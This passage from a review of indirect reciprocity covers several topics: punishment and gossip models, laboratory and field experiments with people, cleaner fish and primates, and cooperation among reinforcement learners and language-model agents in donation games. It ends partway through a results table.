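Refusing to help a defector saves the donor c, whereas punishing reduces the donor's payoff by α and the defector's by β. Under norms like the leading eight, punishment raises the value of a good reputation from b to b + β when errors are rare, because people with bad reputations lose β in addition to not receiving b. For donors to keep punishing, observers must think badly of a donor who merely refuses to help a bad recipient. Otherwise donors would save α and leave the punishing to others.

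Glynatsi and colleagues extended their stability theorem to this case and found that such norms are stable if b + β exceeds both c and α. Without punishment, the leading eight need only that b exceeds c when errors are rare, and the donation game already assumes this. Punishment therefore widens the conditions for cooperation only if something else has made them stricter than that.

Norms that forgive quickly, such as Forgiver, sustain cooperation only if b exceeds 2c. If good donors punish bad recipients, b + β must instead exceed both 2c and c + α. With b = 1.5, c = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 1, cooperation is stable with punishment but not without it.

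In another class of norms, a person with a bad reputation regains a good one by giving up α of their own payoff to reduce a good recipient's payoff by β. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that this could be seen as an apology. Cooperation is stable if b > 2c − α, so a larger α makes cooperation easier to sustain. The condition does not depend on β, which suggests that a fine would work as well without harming the recipient.

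Missing information can also make cooperation harder, depending on what is missing. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, showed that cooperation is unaffected if observers miss some actions and leave the donors' reputations unchanged. If observers see only half of all actions, each action is half as likely to affect the donor's reputation, but reputations last twice as long and are worth twice as much. This result requires that people share the same opinions of each other and stay in the population for a long time.

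The outcome changes if people know a recipient's reputation only with probability q. Cooperation then requires qb > c, as in Nowak's rule. With punishment, q(b + β) must exceed both c and α. Donors help people whose reputation is unknown and punish only those known to be bad, which Kim and Murase compare to the presumption of innocence.

The next table applies these conditions, and the corresponding ones for errors, to an example with b = 2, c = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 4. It considers one problem at a time. For cases where cooperation is stable only with punishment, the last column shows what each person earns from one turn as donor and one as recipient. Defectors in a population of defectors earn 0.

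| Problem | Highest rate without punishment | Highest rate with punishment | Payoff where only punishment works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation is unknown | 50% | 83% | 1 |
| Refusal passes for help | 50% | 83% | 1 |
| Observers assign the wrong reputation | 25% | 42% | −0.4 to −1.3 |
| Intended help fails | 50% | any rate below 100% | −1.2 or less |

In the first two cases, defectors may escape notice but cooperators keep their good reputations. The threat of punishment deters defection, and donors rarely have to carry it out. In the other two cases, many cooperators get bad reputations and others punish them for it. The norm is stable, but everyone would be better off in a population of defectors.

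Punishment is also wasteful when it isn't needed. If observers assign the wrong reputation 2 per cent of the time, people in this example earn 0.98 without punishment and 0.89 with it. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak studied errors of this kind and found that punishment was efficient only in a narrow range of conditions. Kim and Murase's comparison shows why that conclusion doesn't extend to every kind of missing information.

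All of these results assume that people agree about each other's reputations. When they disagree, many cooperators have a bad reputation with somebody, so punishment would probably waste a lot in that case too. The models also ignore retaliation, which could make a punisher lose more than α.

### Group projects with good and bad members

In a donation game, Alice can refuse to help Bob, who has a bad reputation, without hurting anyone else. If they share a project with Charlie, withholding her contribution hurts Charlie as well as Bob. Observers then have to decide whether Bob's reputation excuses the harm to Charlie.

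Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations*, modelled projects with ten members drawn from a population of 60. Each contributor gives up 1, and every member, including the contributor, receives r. Before deciding whether to contribute, a player counts how many of the other nine she considers good. If their share reaches a fixed threshold, she considers the whole group good. She then applies one of the leading eight norms to the group as if it were a single recipient. Opinions are private, outsiders see 90 per cent of projects, and observers misread 5 per cent of actions.

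Without reputations, selection favours contributing only if r is above 1.18. The figure is above 1 because a contribution also benefits the other nine members, who compete with the contributor. With a moderate threshold, all eight norms sustained some cooperation when r was below 1.18. Standing, Consistent Standing, Staying and Judging did so even when r was below 0.5. The other four did less well because under them defectors can again earn approval by refusing to help one another.

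A moderate threshold works best because a low one lets defectors benefit from groups that others still consider good, while under a high one too many groups count as bad. If 90 per cent of people are good, the chance that nine randomly chosen people are all good is only 39 per cent, but the chance that at least five are good is over 99.9 per cent. Under six of the eight norms, however, followers of the norm thought worst of one another when the threshold was moderate, because small differences of opinion about individuals could change the verdict on a whole group.

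When people could change their thresholds, they tended to prefer strict ones when r was low and more relaxed ones when it was high. This pattern was much weaker under norms that let good donors contribute to bad groups without losing their reputation.

A later paper, *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), seems to recommend the opposite of a moderate threshold. Wei, Wang and colleagues searched for stable combinations of third-order assessment rules and action rules in three-member projects, where the group multiplies contributions by R and divides the result equally. With R = 2 and three kinds of error at 2 per cent each, 656 cooperative combinations were evolutionarily stable. At R = 1.1, only 128 remained.

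All 128 rules followed the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". People contribute if both of the others are good, and a good person stops contributing if exactly one of the others is bad. The assessment rule counts this refusal as good, even though it also hurts the other good member. Three-person projects require twelve judgements, and the principle fixes five of them. Each of the other seven can be good or bad, which gives 2⁷ = 128 rules. These seven can vary because groups with two bad members are rare when nearly everyone cooperates. The same principle worked best in projects with four members.

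The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they study different conditions. The 2026 model has small groups, shared opinions and an infinite population. If 2 per cent of people are bad, a member of a group of three sees both others as good 96 per cent of the time, but a member of a group of ten sees all nine others as good only 83 per cent of the time. Private disagreements would lower that figure further. Refusing to cooperate because of one bad member may therefore suit small groups with reliable information better than large groups where people disagree.

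Strictness can also make recovery difficult. In pairwise models with shared opinions, the share of people with good reputations eventually reaches the same level wherever it starts. Wei and colleagues found that under 12 of the 128 combinations, this share can instead settle at either a high level or almost zero. If it starts below a tipping point between the two, people with bad reputations meet too few good groups to redeem themselves. A community that follows one of these norms could then stay uncooperative, although the same norm would sustain cooperation if more people started with good reputations.

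### Reputations of whole groups

People also judge individuals by their group, especially when they know nothing else about them. This weakens each member's reason to treat outsiders well. Suppose a group has m members, and outsiders judge them all by the latest thing any member did to an outsider. If Alice helps an outsider, the group's good reputation lasts until a member next decides whether to help an outsider. On average, one member meets an outside donor in that time, and the chance that it is Alice is 1/m. Her expected benefit from helping is therefore b/m, which exceeds c only if m < b/c. With b = 5 and c = 1, the group must have fewer than five members.

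In larger groups, members need another reason to help outsiders, such as the opinion of their own group. Naoki Masuda's *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (2012) models people who judge members of their own group individually but give all members of another group the same reputation. Masuda found that either favouritism, in which people help only their own group, or cooperation with everyone can be stable, depending on the norm. If people had to judge the treatment of insiders and outsiders by the same norm, only cooperation with everyone was stable.

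In this model, favouritism arises if people excuse members of their own group for refusing to cooperate with outsiders, even if they don't dislike outsiders and the groups don't compete. *Spreading of intolerance under economic stress* (2014) examines when a strategy of hostility to outsiders can invade a tolerant population that follows one of the leading eight norms.

People often belong to several groups that expect different things of them. An official who gives a public job to a cousin may lose the public's respect but gain the family's. If relatives' help is worth more to the official than a good public reputation, a self-interested official will hire the cousin. Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, extended the usual models to people who belong to more than one group. They found that, under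 a range of realistic conditions, reputation in a smaller group undermines reputation in a larger one. Closer ties within families or clans could therefore reduce cooperation in the wider society, even if everyone cares about their reputation.

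## Evidence from people and other animals

No experiment described here reproduces the way strategies spread in the models. Participants arrive with habits they learned elsewhere and play for an hour or two, and their earnings do not affect who takes part next. Experiments can show whether people use reputations as the models assume and whether doing so increases their earnings, but not how the tendency evolved.

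### Helping those who have helped others

Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, ran the first laboratory test. Their 79 participants repeatedly decided whether to give money to another member of their group, knowing they would never meet that person with the roles reversed. Before deciding, they saw how often the recipient had given to others. Recipients who got money had better records, on average, than those who got none.

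Russell and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation through Image Scoring*, repeated the experiment with 60 people in six groups. A player's score was the number of gifts they had made minus the number of refusals. Recipients who got money had scores 0.92 points above the average for their group and round, and those who were refused had scores 0.46 points below it. The difference was significant (p = 0.015), but the analysis left out eleven players who always gave or always refused. In a second analysis of the decisions, the effect was significant only without those players.

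In this experiment, players' final scores had no significant correlation with their earnings (r = −0.14), and players who gave more often earned less (r = −0.52). This was partly because the computer assigned the roles at random, so players who had more chances to give had fewer chances to receive. The study is good evidence that people notice reputations, but not that a good reputation earns back what a player gives to build it.

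Russell and colleagues also found nine earlier experiments based on the same game, all of which supported the original result. None used exactly the same method or analysis, and five came from the original researchers.

People might also help simply because someone has just helped them. *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity* (2016) reports an experiment that tested this motive separately by arranging participants in long chains. Cooperation was fairly high and stable when players could respond to what others had done. It declined when they could only pass on the treatment they had received, and there was no sign that being helped made them more helpful.

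A reputation earned in one activity can also matter in another. In 2002, Milinski, Dirk Semmann and Hans-Jürgen Krambeck had groups of six students alternate between contributing to a common fund and deciding whether to help one another. Contributions stayed high as long as players expected more rounds of helping, but quickly fell towards zero once they knew none would follow. In a related experiment, the same researchers found that players rewarded one another for donating to UNICEF.

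### Helping in order to be seen

The collapse of contributions suggests that many students gave mainly to protect their reputations. To measure this motive, researchers need to compare donors who can gain a reputation with donors who cannot. Engelmann and Fischbacher made this comparison with 80 students in Zurich in *Indirect Reciprocity and Strategic Reputation Building in an Experimental Helping Game* (2004; revised version published 2009). Five groups of 16 played 80 rounds in random pairs. Helping took 6 points from the donor and gave the recipient 15.

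Each student had a public score in only one half of the experiment. The score showed how often they had helped in their last five turns as donor. Donors without a public score could see the scores of recipients who had one, but nobody would learn how the donors themselves behaved. The table shows how often donors helped recipients who had already made at least five decisions:

| | Recipient has a public score | Recipient has no public score |
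|---|---|---|
| **Donor has a public score** | 74% | 69% |
| **Donor has no public score** | 37% | 32% |

Donors were about twice as likely to help when the decision affected their own score. But even donors without a score favoured recipients who had helped others. In the five groups, they were an estimated 49 to 93 percentage points more likely to help a recipient who had always helped than one who never had. For donors with a score, the difference was only 30 to 62 points. This fits Leimar and Hammerstein's argument that donors who care about their own scores have little reason to be selective.

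A quarter of the students never helped without a public score but did help when they had one. Twelve of these 20 also ignored recipients' scores, making them the kind of player that Leimar and Hammerstein expected to displace discriminators. The most common public score, four out of five, was also the most profitable, with an average return of 2.4 points per round compared with 1.9 for a perfect score. The most common private score was zero.

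Students whose behavior depended strongly on whether they had a score earned more than those whose behavior did not. Students who ignored recipients' scores also earned more than those who used them (discriminators), but this difference was not significant. If earnings had determined who played in the next generation, discriminators might have become rarer. This is probably as close as a laboratory study of this kind comes to testing the evolutionary argument, and the result counts against image scoring. But the study covers only one generation, and an advantage in one mix of players could disappear once the mix changed.

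Donors without a score may also have had a selfish reason to refuse selfish recipients. In groups of 16, two students met about five times on average over the 80 rounds, so a donor could benefit later from teaching others to be helpful. The 32 per cent rate of help without any scores need not come from pure altruism either, because people may bring habits from ordinary life, where somebody is often watching.

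The prospect of gossip can have a similar effect to a public score. In an experiment reported in *Gossip in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Wu, Balliet and colleagues, 2019), 80 of 240 students divided 100 units of money between themselves and another student. They gave an average of 53 units if the recipient's opinion of them would reach their next partner, and 43 if it would not. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers did not assign students to the conditions at random.

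Outside the laboratory, the best-known evidence comes from a 2013 study by Erez Yoeli, Moshe Hoffman, David Rand and Martin Nowak. They worked with a Californian electricity company that wanted residents to let it reduce their air conditioning at times of high demand, which helps prevent blackouts for everyone. The study covered 2,413 residents. Volunteers signed up on sheets posted in shared areas, using either their name and unit number or an anonymous code.

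Three times as many people signed up when the sheet showed their names. This effect was more than four times that of the 25 dollars the company had previously offered. It was also larger in apartment buildings than in separate houses, and larger among owners than among tenants, who tend to move away sooner. These differences make sense if people cared what their neighbours would think. But the researchers did not observe whether neighbours later treated volunteers any better, so the experiment tests only the donor's side of indirect reciprocity.

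*Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment* (2016) tested whether people are more likely to help someone who has helped others. The researchers created profiles on a website where members offer one another free services, then asked real members for help. Members were more likely to agree if the profile showed that the person had helped others. The profiles were otherwise alike, so the helping history must have made the difference. Members may still have had a selfish motive, because someone with a record of offering the service might be a useful contact.

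### Excuses for refusing to help

The scores in the Zurich experiment did not show whom a person had refused, so donors could not distinguish people who refused defectors from people who were selfish. Other researchers have given donors this second-order information, and Tateishi and Imada review their conflicting results.

An early experiment found no sign that people excuse justified defection. In *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001) showed all players what others had done, but showed only some players how the recipients of those actions had behaved in the past. This extra information did not change how players treated someone who had dealt with a defector. The researchers suggested that so many histories might be too hard to track.

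In 2009, Aljaž Ule and colleagues let donors buy second-order information at a small price. Some donors used it, but among those who helped conditionally, about twice as many relied only on the recipient's own actions.

Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels had found stronger support in 2005. They told donors either nothing about the recipient, the recipient's last action, or both that action and the last action of the person it affected. Donors cooperated most when they had the most information. People who had refused a selfish recipient were more likely to get help than those who had refused a generous one.

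Later studies by Violet Swakman and colleagues (2016), Isamu Okada and colleagues (2018) and Hitoshi Yamamoto and colleagues (2020) suggest why the results vary. In all three, second-order information mattered when a person had refused to help but not when they had helped. In Swakman's experiment, for example, donors were more willing to help someone who had refused a bad recipient than someone who had refused a good one.

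Checking a recipient's reputation only when someone refuses to help them makes sense under Simple Standing, which approves of all help, but under Stern Judging the observer would need to check every time. Some people do seem to consider the recipient's reputation even when help is given. In a 2008 study with written scenarios, Rie Mashima and Nobuyuki Takahashi found that people considered it more generous to help a bad recipient than a good one, but were more willing to cooperate with someone who had helped a good recipient.

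Tateishi and Imada tested whether people pay more attention to second-order information within their own group. They divided 604 Japanese adults into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each participant read descriptions of 16 donors and rated their reputations from 0 to 100. The donors had given or refused money to recipients with a record of either five gifts or five refusals.

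Donors who refused a good recipient were rated about 16 points lower than those who refused a bad one. Donors who helped a good recipient were rated only about 4 points higher than those who helped a bad one. This gap between helpers was about 6 points larger when donor and recipient both belonged to the participant's group than when both belonged to the other group. Group membership did not clearly affect how people judged refusals.

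Participants considered refusing to help a bad recipient roughly neutral, a judgement between those of image scoring and Simple Standing. Samu, Számadó and Takács (2020), in *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation*, found something similar in a Prisoner's Dilemma with real payments. Players with good reputations who defected against someone with a bad reputation lost some points on the reputation scale but stayed in its upper half.

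The stability condition for shared reputations gives an idea of whether such a partial excuse is enough. Suppose observers always approve of help, never approve of refusing a good recipient, and approve of refusing a bad one with probability y. If there are no errors, a donor who refuses a bad recipient saves c but loses (1 − y)b in future help. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if

y > 1 − c/b.

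Observers must excuse more than two thirds of such refusals when b is three times c, as in Tateishi and Imada's scenarios, and more than 80 per cent when b is five times c. A neutral rating cannot be converted directly into a probability, but these results suggest that many people excuse such refusals less than discriminators need.

Participants also said whether they would give money to each donor, and these answers did not match the ratings. The odds that they were willing to give were about three times as high for a donor who had refused a good recipient as for one who had refused a bad recipient. Tateishi and Imada suggest that participants may have disliked people who gave in all five rounds, but say they have no clear explanation.

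Participants were also much more willing to give to donors who had helped a good recipient than to those who had helped a bad one. So their willingness followed the recipient's record, whatever the donor had done. Some participants may have confused the donor with the recipient, although the researchers checked their understanding before each set of answers. No real money depended on these choices, so they are weak evidence of how people would behave in a paid game.

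### Gossip in place of direct observation

Most experiments on gossip compare it with having no information. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* points out that this makes it hard to separate the effect of gossip from that of reputation. A better test compares gossip with direct observation.

In 2007, Sommerfeld, Krambeck, Semmann and Milinski compared gossip with direct observation. Students wrote short comments about how others had behaved, and the comments reflected that behavior fairly well. Readers used them to decide whom to help, but cooperated less than when they saw the behavior for themselves. The comments influenced decisions even when readers could also see the full record, so false gossip might sometimes override the facts.

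Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2008), in *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness*, then tested whether several comments would work better. They recruited 132 students in groups of twelve. A donor could give up 1.25 euros so that the recipient received 2 euros. After six rounds, each student read the full records of three others, one at a time, and wrote a comment of up to 50 characters about each. Donors later saw a recipient's full record, one comment about the recipient, or three comments by different people. The researchers' fitted lines give these rates of help:

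| Recipient's earlier behavior | Donor sees the full record | Donor reads one comment | Donor reads three comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped once in six rounds | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| Helped three times | 55% | 45% | 43% |
| Helped six times | 80% | 75% | 84% |

Three comments made donors more selective than the full record did. According to the 2022 paper, this study shows that gossip increased cooperation compared with direct observation. But the fitted lines suggest that three comments increased help only for recipients who had helped in nearly every round, and reduced it for other recipients. Each line is fitted to only six group averages, some based on few decisions.

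In other rounds, donors read comments that the researchers had chosen but presented as other students' comments. Donors helped more when most of the comments were positive than when most were negative, so one misleading comment should do limited harm among several honest ones. The students who wrote the real comments had little reason to lie, though, because they never played with the people they described.

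In the 2022 paper's simulation, truthful gossip added little to first-hand information when agents met at random. Gossip from agents who always called their previous partner uncooperative greatly reduced cooperation. But the agents believed everything they heard, so the simulation doesn't show how people would respond to such gossip.

Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, recruited 265 people online to play four rounds of a game in which group members contribute to a common fund. In some groups, players could send free notes about one another to future partners. In others, they could remove three of another player's points for each point they spent. The remaining groups had both options or neither.

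Players contributed an average of 7.4 points per round with gossip and 6.4 without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.051). Punishment had no significant overall effect on contributions, although it may have raised them in the last two rounds. The effects on total earnings were clearer. Players who could gossip earned an average of 64.3 points, compared with 55.9 for those who could not, while the option to punish lowered average earnings from 65.0 to 55.2.

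Gossip raised earnings by 13.3 points in groups that could also punish. The reported differences imply a gain of only about 3.4 points, roughly the margin of error, in groups that could not. Gossip seems to have helped largely because people who could gossip punished each other less. The comparison also favours gossip because participants had to pay to punish but not to gossip.

Players who had been able to gossip were also more trusting in a later game without gossip. They sent 7.9 points to a new partner instead of 6.4, and returned 40 per cent of what they received instead of 32 per cent. This may mean that gossip creates lasting habits of cooperation, but the later game had only two rounds.

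Gossip had much less effect in the experiment by Samu and colleagues, where players gossiped by sending the same three faces as in Samu and Takács's later study. The researchers varied whether players had a limited number of reputation points to award and whether a good reputation earned money:

| Reputation points | Does reputation earn money? | Cooperation before gossip | Cooperation in the first round with gossip |
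|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | no | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| Unlimited | yes | 29.1% | 33.8% |
| Limited | no | 21.6% | 28.4% |
| Limited | yes | 21.1% | 32.9% |

Only the last increase was significant. Cooperation later fell back to its original level or below in all four conditions, even though the messages mostly matched what players had done. Players could not choose their partners, and they sent only 52 per cent of possible messages. Accurate gossip therefore does not guarantee cooperation, at least when people learn little about each partner and cannot avoid bad ones.

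### How honest people are when they gossip

In *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* (Giardini, Vilone and colleagues, 2021), 160 students in Valencia had a reason to care about what others heard, because they knew that two randomly chosen leaders would pick their teams in the final round. In one condition, only the team that contributed more would get paid for that round.

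Students in this competitive condition contributed more, and cooperators were more honest than defectors. Of the messages that began "I know that", 62 per cent were true and 22 per cent were false. The other 16 per cent were about people the sender had never played with, so senders with first-hand experience were honest about three times in four. Messages that began "Someone told me that" were false more often (39 per cent), perhaps because it is harder to blame someone for repeating a rumour.

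Other experiments reviewed in the 2022 paper found similar levels of honesty. Dietmar Fehr and Matthias Sutter classified 75 per cent of messages as truthful, 7 per cent as untruthful and the rest as unclear. Kim Peters and Miguel Fonseca found that people lied twice as often when they were competing, but mostly by exaggerating to help the listener. People in these experiments were far more honest than the random mix of honest and dishonest speakers that destroyed cooperation in Számadó and colleagues' simulations. Their honesty may depend on the small sums at stake.

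Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021) studied gossip in *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* by texting 309 Dutch adults four times a day for ten days. Each time, they asked whether the person had recently told or heard something about someone who was absent. Participants described such a conversation in 5,284 of their 9,923 replies.

About 36 per cent of the gossip was negative, 33 per cent positive and 32 per cent neutral. About 61 per cent included information about whether the person was trustworthy, but only 15 per cent concerned a broken social rule. Gossip therefore carries the sort of information that indirect reciprocity depends on, as well as much other information.

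People believed nearly all the gossip they heard. They considered 63 per cent of it definitely true, and their average rating was 6.4 out of 7. They were slightly more sceptical when the speaker had a conflict of interest with the person under discussion, but they were no more likely to believe a story they had heard from several sources. Cross-checking therefore seems to matter little in ordinary conversation.

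Such trust may be reasonable, since people usually gossiped with someone they valued, and three quarters of the stories came from first-hand experience. Participants who thought better of a person after hearing gossip also said they were more willing to help that person and less likely to avoid them. But Dores Cruz and colleagues did not check whether the stories were true or whether anyone acted on their stated intentions.

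### Medieval traders and illegal markets

Traders have much more at stake than students in a laboratory. In articles from 1989 and 1993, the economic historian Avner Greif argued that reputation supported long-distance trade among the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Many of their letters survive in the Cairo Geniza, a collection of old papers from a synagogue.

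A merchant in Egypt might send goods to an agent in Sicily, who could sell them and keep the money. According to Greif, the Maghribi traders warned one another about dishonest agents, and all refused to employ a cheat until he had compensated his victim. A trader could cheat a known cheat without losing his own good name, so if Greif is right, the Maghribi traders practised a form of justified defection.

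Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie challenged this account in 2012. They found little evidence in the letters that the whole group ever boycotted anyone, and argued that the traders also relied on courts and did business with outsiders. Greif replied that they had misread the documents and that legal action played only a small part.

The letters are good evidence that merchants worried about their reputations and shared news about one another, but weaker evidence that reputation alone kept agents honest. The traders also had family ties, long business relationships and access to courts, and there is no comparable group available that lacked only the exchange of news. Refusing to employ a known cheat is also in a merchant's own interest, so even a real boycott could be partner choice and need not involve any sacrifice.

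Illegal online markets have fewer of the other safeguards, because buyers and sellers are anonymous and a cheated buyer cannot go to court. In a study of Silk Road, the first such market for drugs, sellers with good ratings got higher prices and sold their goods faster, according to NSCR, a Dutch crime research institute. Later studies have had mixed results. Some found no effect on prices, and others found that ratings mattered mainly to first-time buyers. A 2021 meta-analysis by Ruohuang Jiao, Wojtek Przepiorka and Vincent Buskens found a positive effect overall.

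Traders in these markets get information from forums as well as ratings. *Governing the Agora* (Macanovic, Przepiorka and Buskens, 2026) combined records of sales and ratings from two large illegal markets with discussions in their forums. Traders and administrators used the forums to deal with misconduct, although standard ratings were available. When people suspected a seller with a good reputation of fraud, forum discussions resolved the matter faster than ratings did.

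Arithmetic may explain part of the difference. If a seller has 1,000 good ratings and then cheats ten buyers, 99 per cent of the ratings are still good. A forum lets the ten victims compare their experiences and warn others at once. But the forums in this study had administrators, so the result does not show how well gossip would work without anyone in charge. The researchers also observed existing markets without varying who could use a forum, so it is hard to know how much fraud the discussions prevented.

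### Cleaner fish, apes and monkeys

Some animals also respond to how others behave towards third parties. The best evidence comes from the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites from the skin of larger fish, called clients. Cleaners cooperate by eating parasites and cheat by eating the client's protective mucus, which they prefer.

In 2006, Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter reported that client fish spent more time near a cleaner fish they had seen cooperate than near one whose behavior they did not know. Cleaners also learned to eat food they liked less when this gave them access to a second source of food. In a 2011 study by Ana Pinto and colleagues, cleaners cheated clients less when other clients were present.

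In 2002, Bshary described a form of deception. Some cleaner fish rubbed small clients with their fins, a service that provides the cleaner with no food, and then bit the larger clients that approached. This resembles Alexander's cheat, who appears generous to fool an observer.

These studies show that animals can benefit from a good reputation without language or moral rules. But they are better examples of partner choice than of indirect reciprocity, because a client gives up nothing by choosing a better cleaner.

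Evidence from other primates is weaker and less consistent. In a 2008 study by Francys Subiaul and colleagues, chimpanzees learned to beg from a person who had given food to others rather than from one who had refused. James Anderson and colleagues found in 2013 that capuchin monkeys were less likely to take food from people who had refused to help someone. But in 2018 Christopher Krupenye and Brian Hare reported that bonobos often preferred individuals who hindered others to those who helped, perhaps because they saw hindering as a sign of dominance.

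The theory requires agents not only to choose generous partners but also to try to improve their own reputations. In 2012, Jan Engelmann, Esther Herrmann and Michael Tomasello tested whether chimpanzees and five-year-old children try to improve theirs. The children stole less and helped more when another child was watching, but being watched made no difference to the chimpanzees.

Most of these primate studies used few animals, and several asked them to judge humans. An animal may therefore fail because the task is unnatural, or succeed only because it has learned who is likely to provide food. Dores Cruz and colleagues consider gossip unique to humans. If that is right, and if chimpanzees do not care who is watching them, the human concern with reputation probably developed after the two lineages separated. Comparing living species can suggest when this concern developed, but it cannot show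 whether indirect reciprocity, partner choice or something else made it advantageous.

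## Reputation among learning programs and language models

Unlike cleaner fish, the agents in most of the models above don't learn from their own experience. Experiments with programs that learn from their rewards, or reason about a game before acting, test whether reputation still sustains cooperation when agents work out their own strategies.

Selection favors individuals whose total payoffs are higher than others', so a strategy with a wasteful habit can survive as long as its rivals do worse. A learning program tends to drop such a habit because it compares its own options in each situation it meets.

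### Learning from reward

Geng and colleagues studied reinforcement learners, programs that adjust their behavior based on past rewards. Each learner keeps a table estimating how much helping and refusing will earn in each situation. It usually picks the action with the higher estimate, sometimes tries one at random, and then corrects the estimate. Before an encounter, it observes its own reputation and, with probability q, its partner's. If it can't observe its partner's reputation, it treats the partner as good. Both players then decide whether to help each other, and a fixed assessment rule updates both reputations. Learners discount future rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward one encounter ahead counts γ times as much as one now, and a reward two encounters ahead counts γ² times as much.

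Under image scoring, refusing a good partner saves c but leaves the learner with a bad reputation. The next partner notices this with probability q and withholds b. Helping good partners is therefore the better choice if

γq > c/b.

With b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.9, γ must exceed about 0.22.

This result depends on the program forcing learners to refuse partners they know to be bad. If learners could choose freely, they would help bad partners too, for the reason Leimar and Hammerstein gave. The leading eight norms don't need this restriction. When learners know every reputation and rarely experiment, each norm's cooperative strategy is stable if γ > c/b.

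The learners in the simulations learned to cooperate even though they preferred defection at the start. In the image scoring simulation, their random early behavior helped cooperation begin. At first they acted at random whenever they had a choice, so a good partner got help half the time. A bad partner got help half the time when the other player didn't know its reputation, and never when the player did. With b = 5 and q = 0.9, a good reputation was therefore worth about 2.25 in the next encounter from the start, more than twice what a helper gave up. Geng and colleagues also attribute a role to chance, because learners estimate rewards from small samples, and lucky samples can lead them away from defection, much as random drift can in a small population.

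These learners choose their actions but not the rule for judging them. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), programs pass their assessments to neighbours in a network, and the norm develops along with cooperation. Earlier programs had more help. One design built in Stern Judging, and another added agents with fixed rules to teach the rest. The program in *The Reciprocity Gradient* learns discrimination from the donation game's payoffs alone, but it needs a model of its opponents to predict how its actions will change theirs.

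### Strategies passed on in words

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, can read the rules of a game and write a strategy before earning anything. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), twelve copies of a model each wrote a strategy and then played twelve rounds. Donors could give any amount of their resources, recipients received double that amount, and no pair met twice. The six richest agents survived into the next generation, joined by six new agents that read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

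Vallinder and Hughes ran five ten-generation simulations with each of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. These models date from 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them. On average, Claude agents grew more generous over the generations, while GPT-4o agents grew less generous. In several Gemini runs, cooperation rose for a while and then collapsed.

Even with Claude, cooperation took hold in only three of the five runs. Average donations in the first generation were 50, 53 and 54 per cent of resources in those three runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity, which would fit the barriers in the mathematical models. But with only five runs, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the two failed runs had the lowest initial donations even if initial generosity made no difference.

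Donors saw what the recipient had last given, what the agent who received that gift had given before, and the same information one step further back. When donors saw only the recipient's own last gift, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents. The extra information may have helped donors recognize justified defection, or it may just have shown them how generous everyone was.

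In another version, donors could give up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14 per cent of encounters and became much poorer. Claude agents did it in only 0.06 per cent of encounters, about four times across all five runs, and ended up somewhat richer. That difference could be luck, but if the option to punish did help them, it must have done so mainly as a threat.

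It is also unclear whether selection caused the changes. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Donations could therefore have risen or fallen because each model rewrites advice in its own way. Ruling this out requires a comparison group in which success does not affect which agents survive. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes such a group, though in a different game.

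*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects that the results of such simulations follow largely from the payoffs the experimenter chooses. Payoffs can't fully explain the results here, since all three models faced the same payoffs and behaved differently. A related objection is harder to dismiss: the models' training data probably included writing about these games, so the models may be repeating what people have written about cooperation.

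### Gossip between self-interested agents

Agents in that experiment received an accurate record of past gifts. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead made agents rely on what other agents reported. They told each agent to be rational and far-sighted and to care only about its own payoff. No pair met twice. After each decision the recipient, who was the only witness, sent everyone a short message about the donor in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical.

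Zhu and colleagues first worked out what such agents should do. If everyone knows which round is the last, a donor in that round gains nothing from a good reputation and refuses to give. The donor in the round before can foresee this and refuses too, and so on back to the start, so only defection is stable. If there is no last round but nobody gossips, defection is still the only stable outcome, because the one agent who knows what a donor did will never meet that donor again.

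Public gossip changes this because a donor who refuses to help and gets a bad name receives nothing from then on. Agents alternate between the two roles, so a donor who helps now can expect a total payoff of −c + γb − γ²c + γ³b + …, which equals (γb − c)/(1 − γ²), if everyone keeps helping. Cooperation can therefore be stable if γ is at least c/b. Universal defection also remains stable, as in the earlier models.

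The strategy in their proof has the same weakness as image scoring. A donor who refuses to help a known defector gets reported for it, and so would do better to help. The result holds if donors ignore reports of justified defection. Even then, recipients neither gain nor lose by reporting truthfully.

In the experiments, b was 5, c was 1 and γ was normally 0.99. Nine agents played 36 rounds, one pair per round, so every possible pair met once and each agent was the donor four times. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs. According to the theory, cooperation can be stable only when agents gossip and there is no last round, a condition shown in just one column.

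| Model | Type | No gossip, no last round | Gossip, no last round | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, no last round, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
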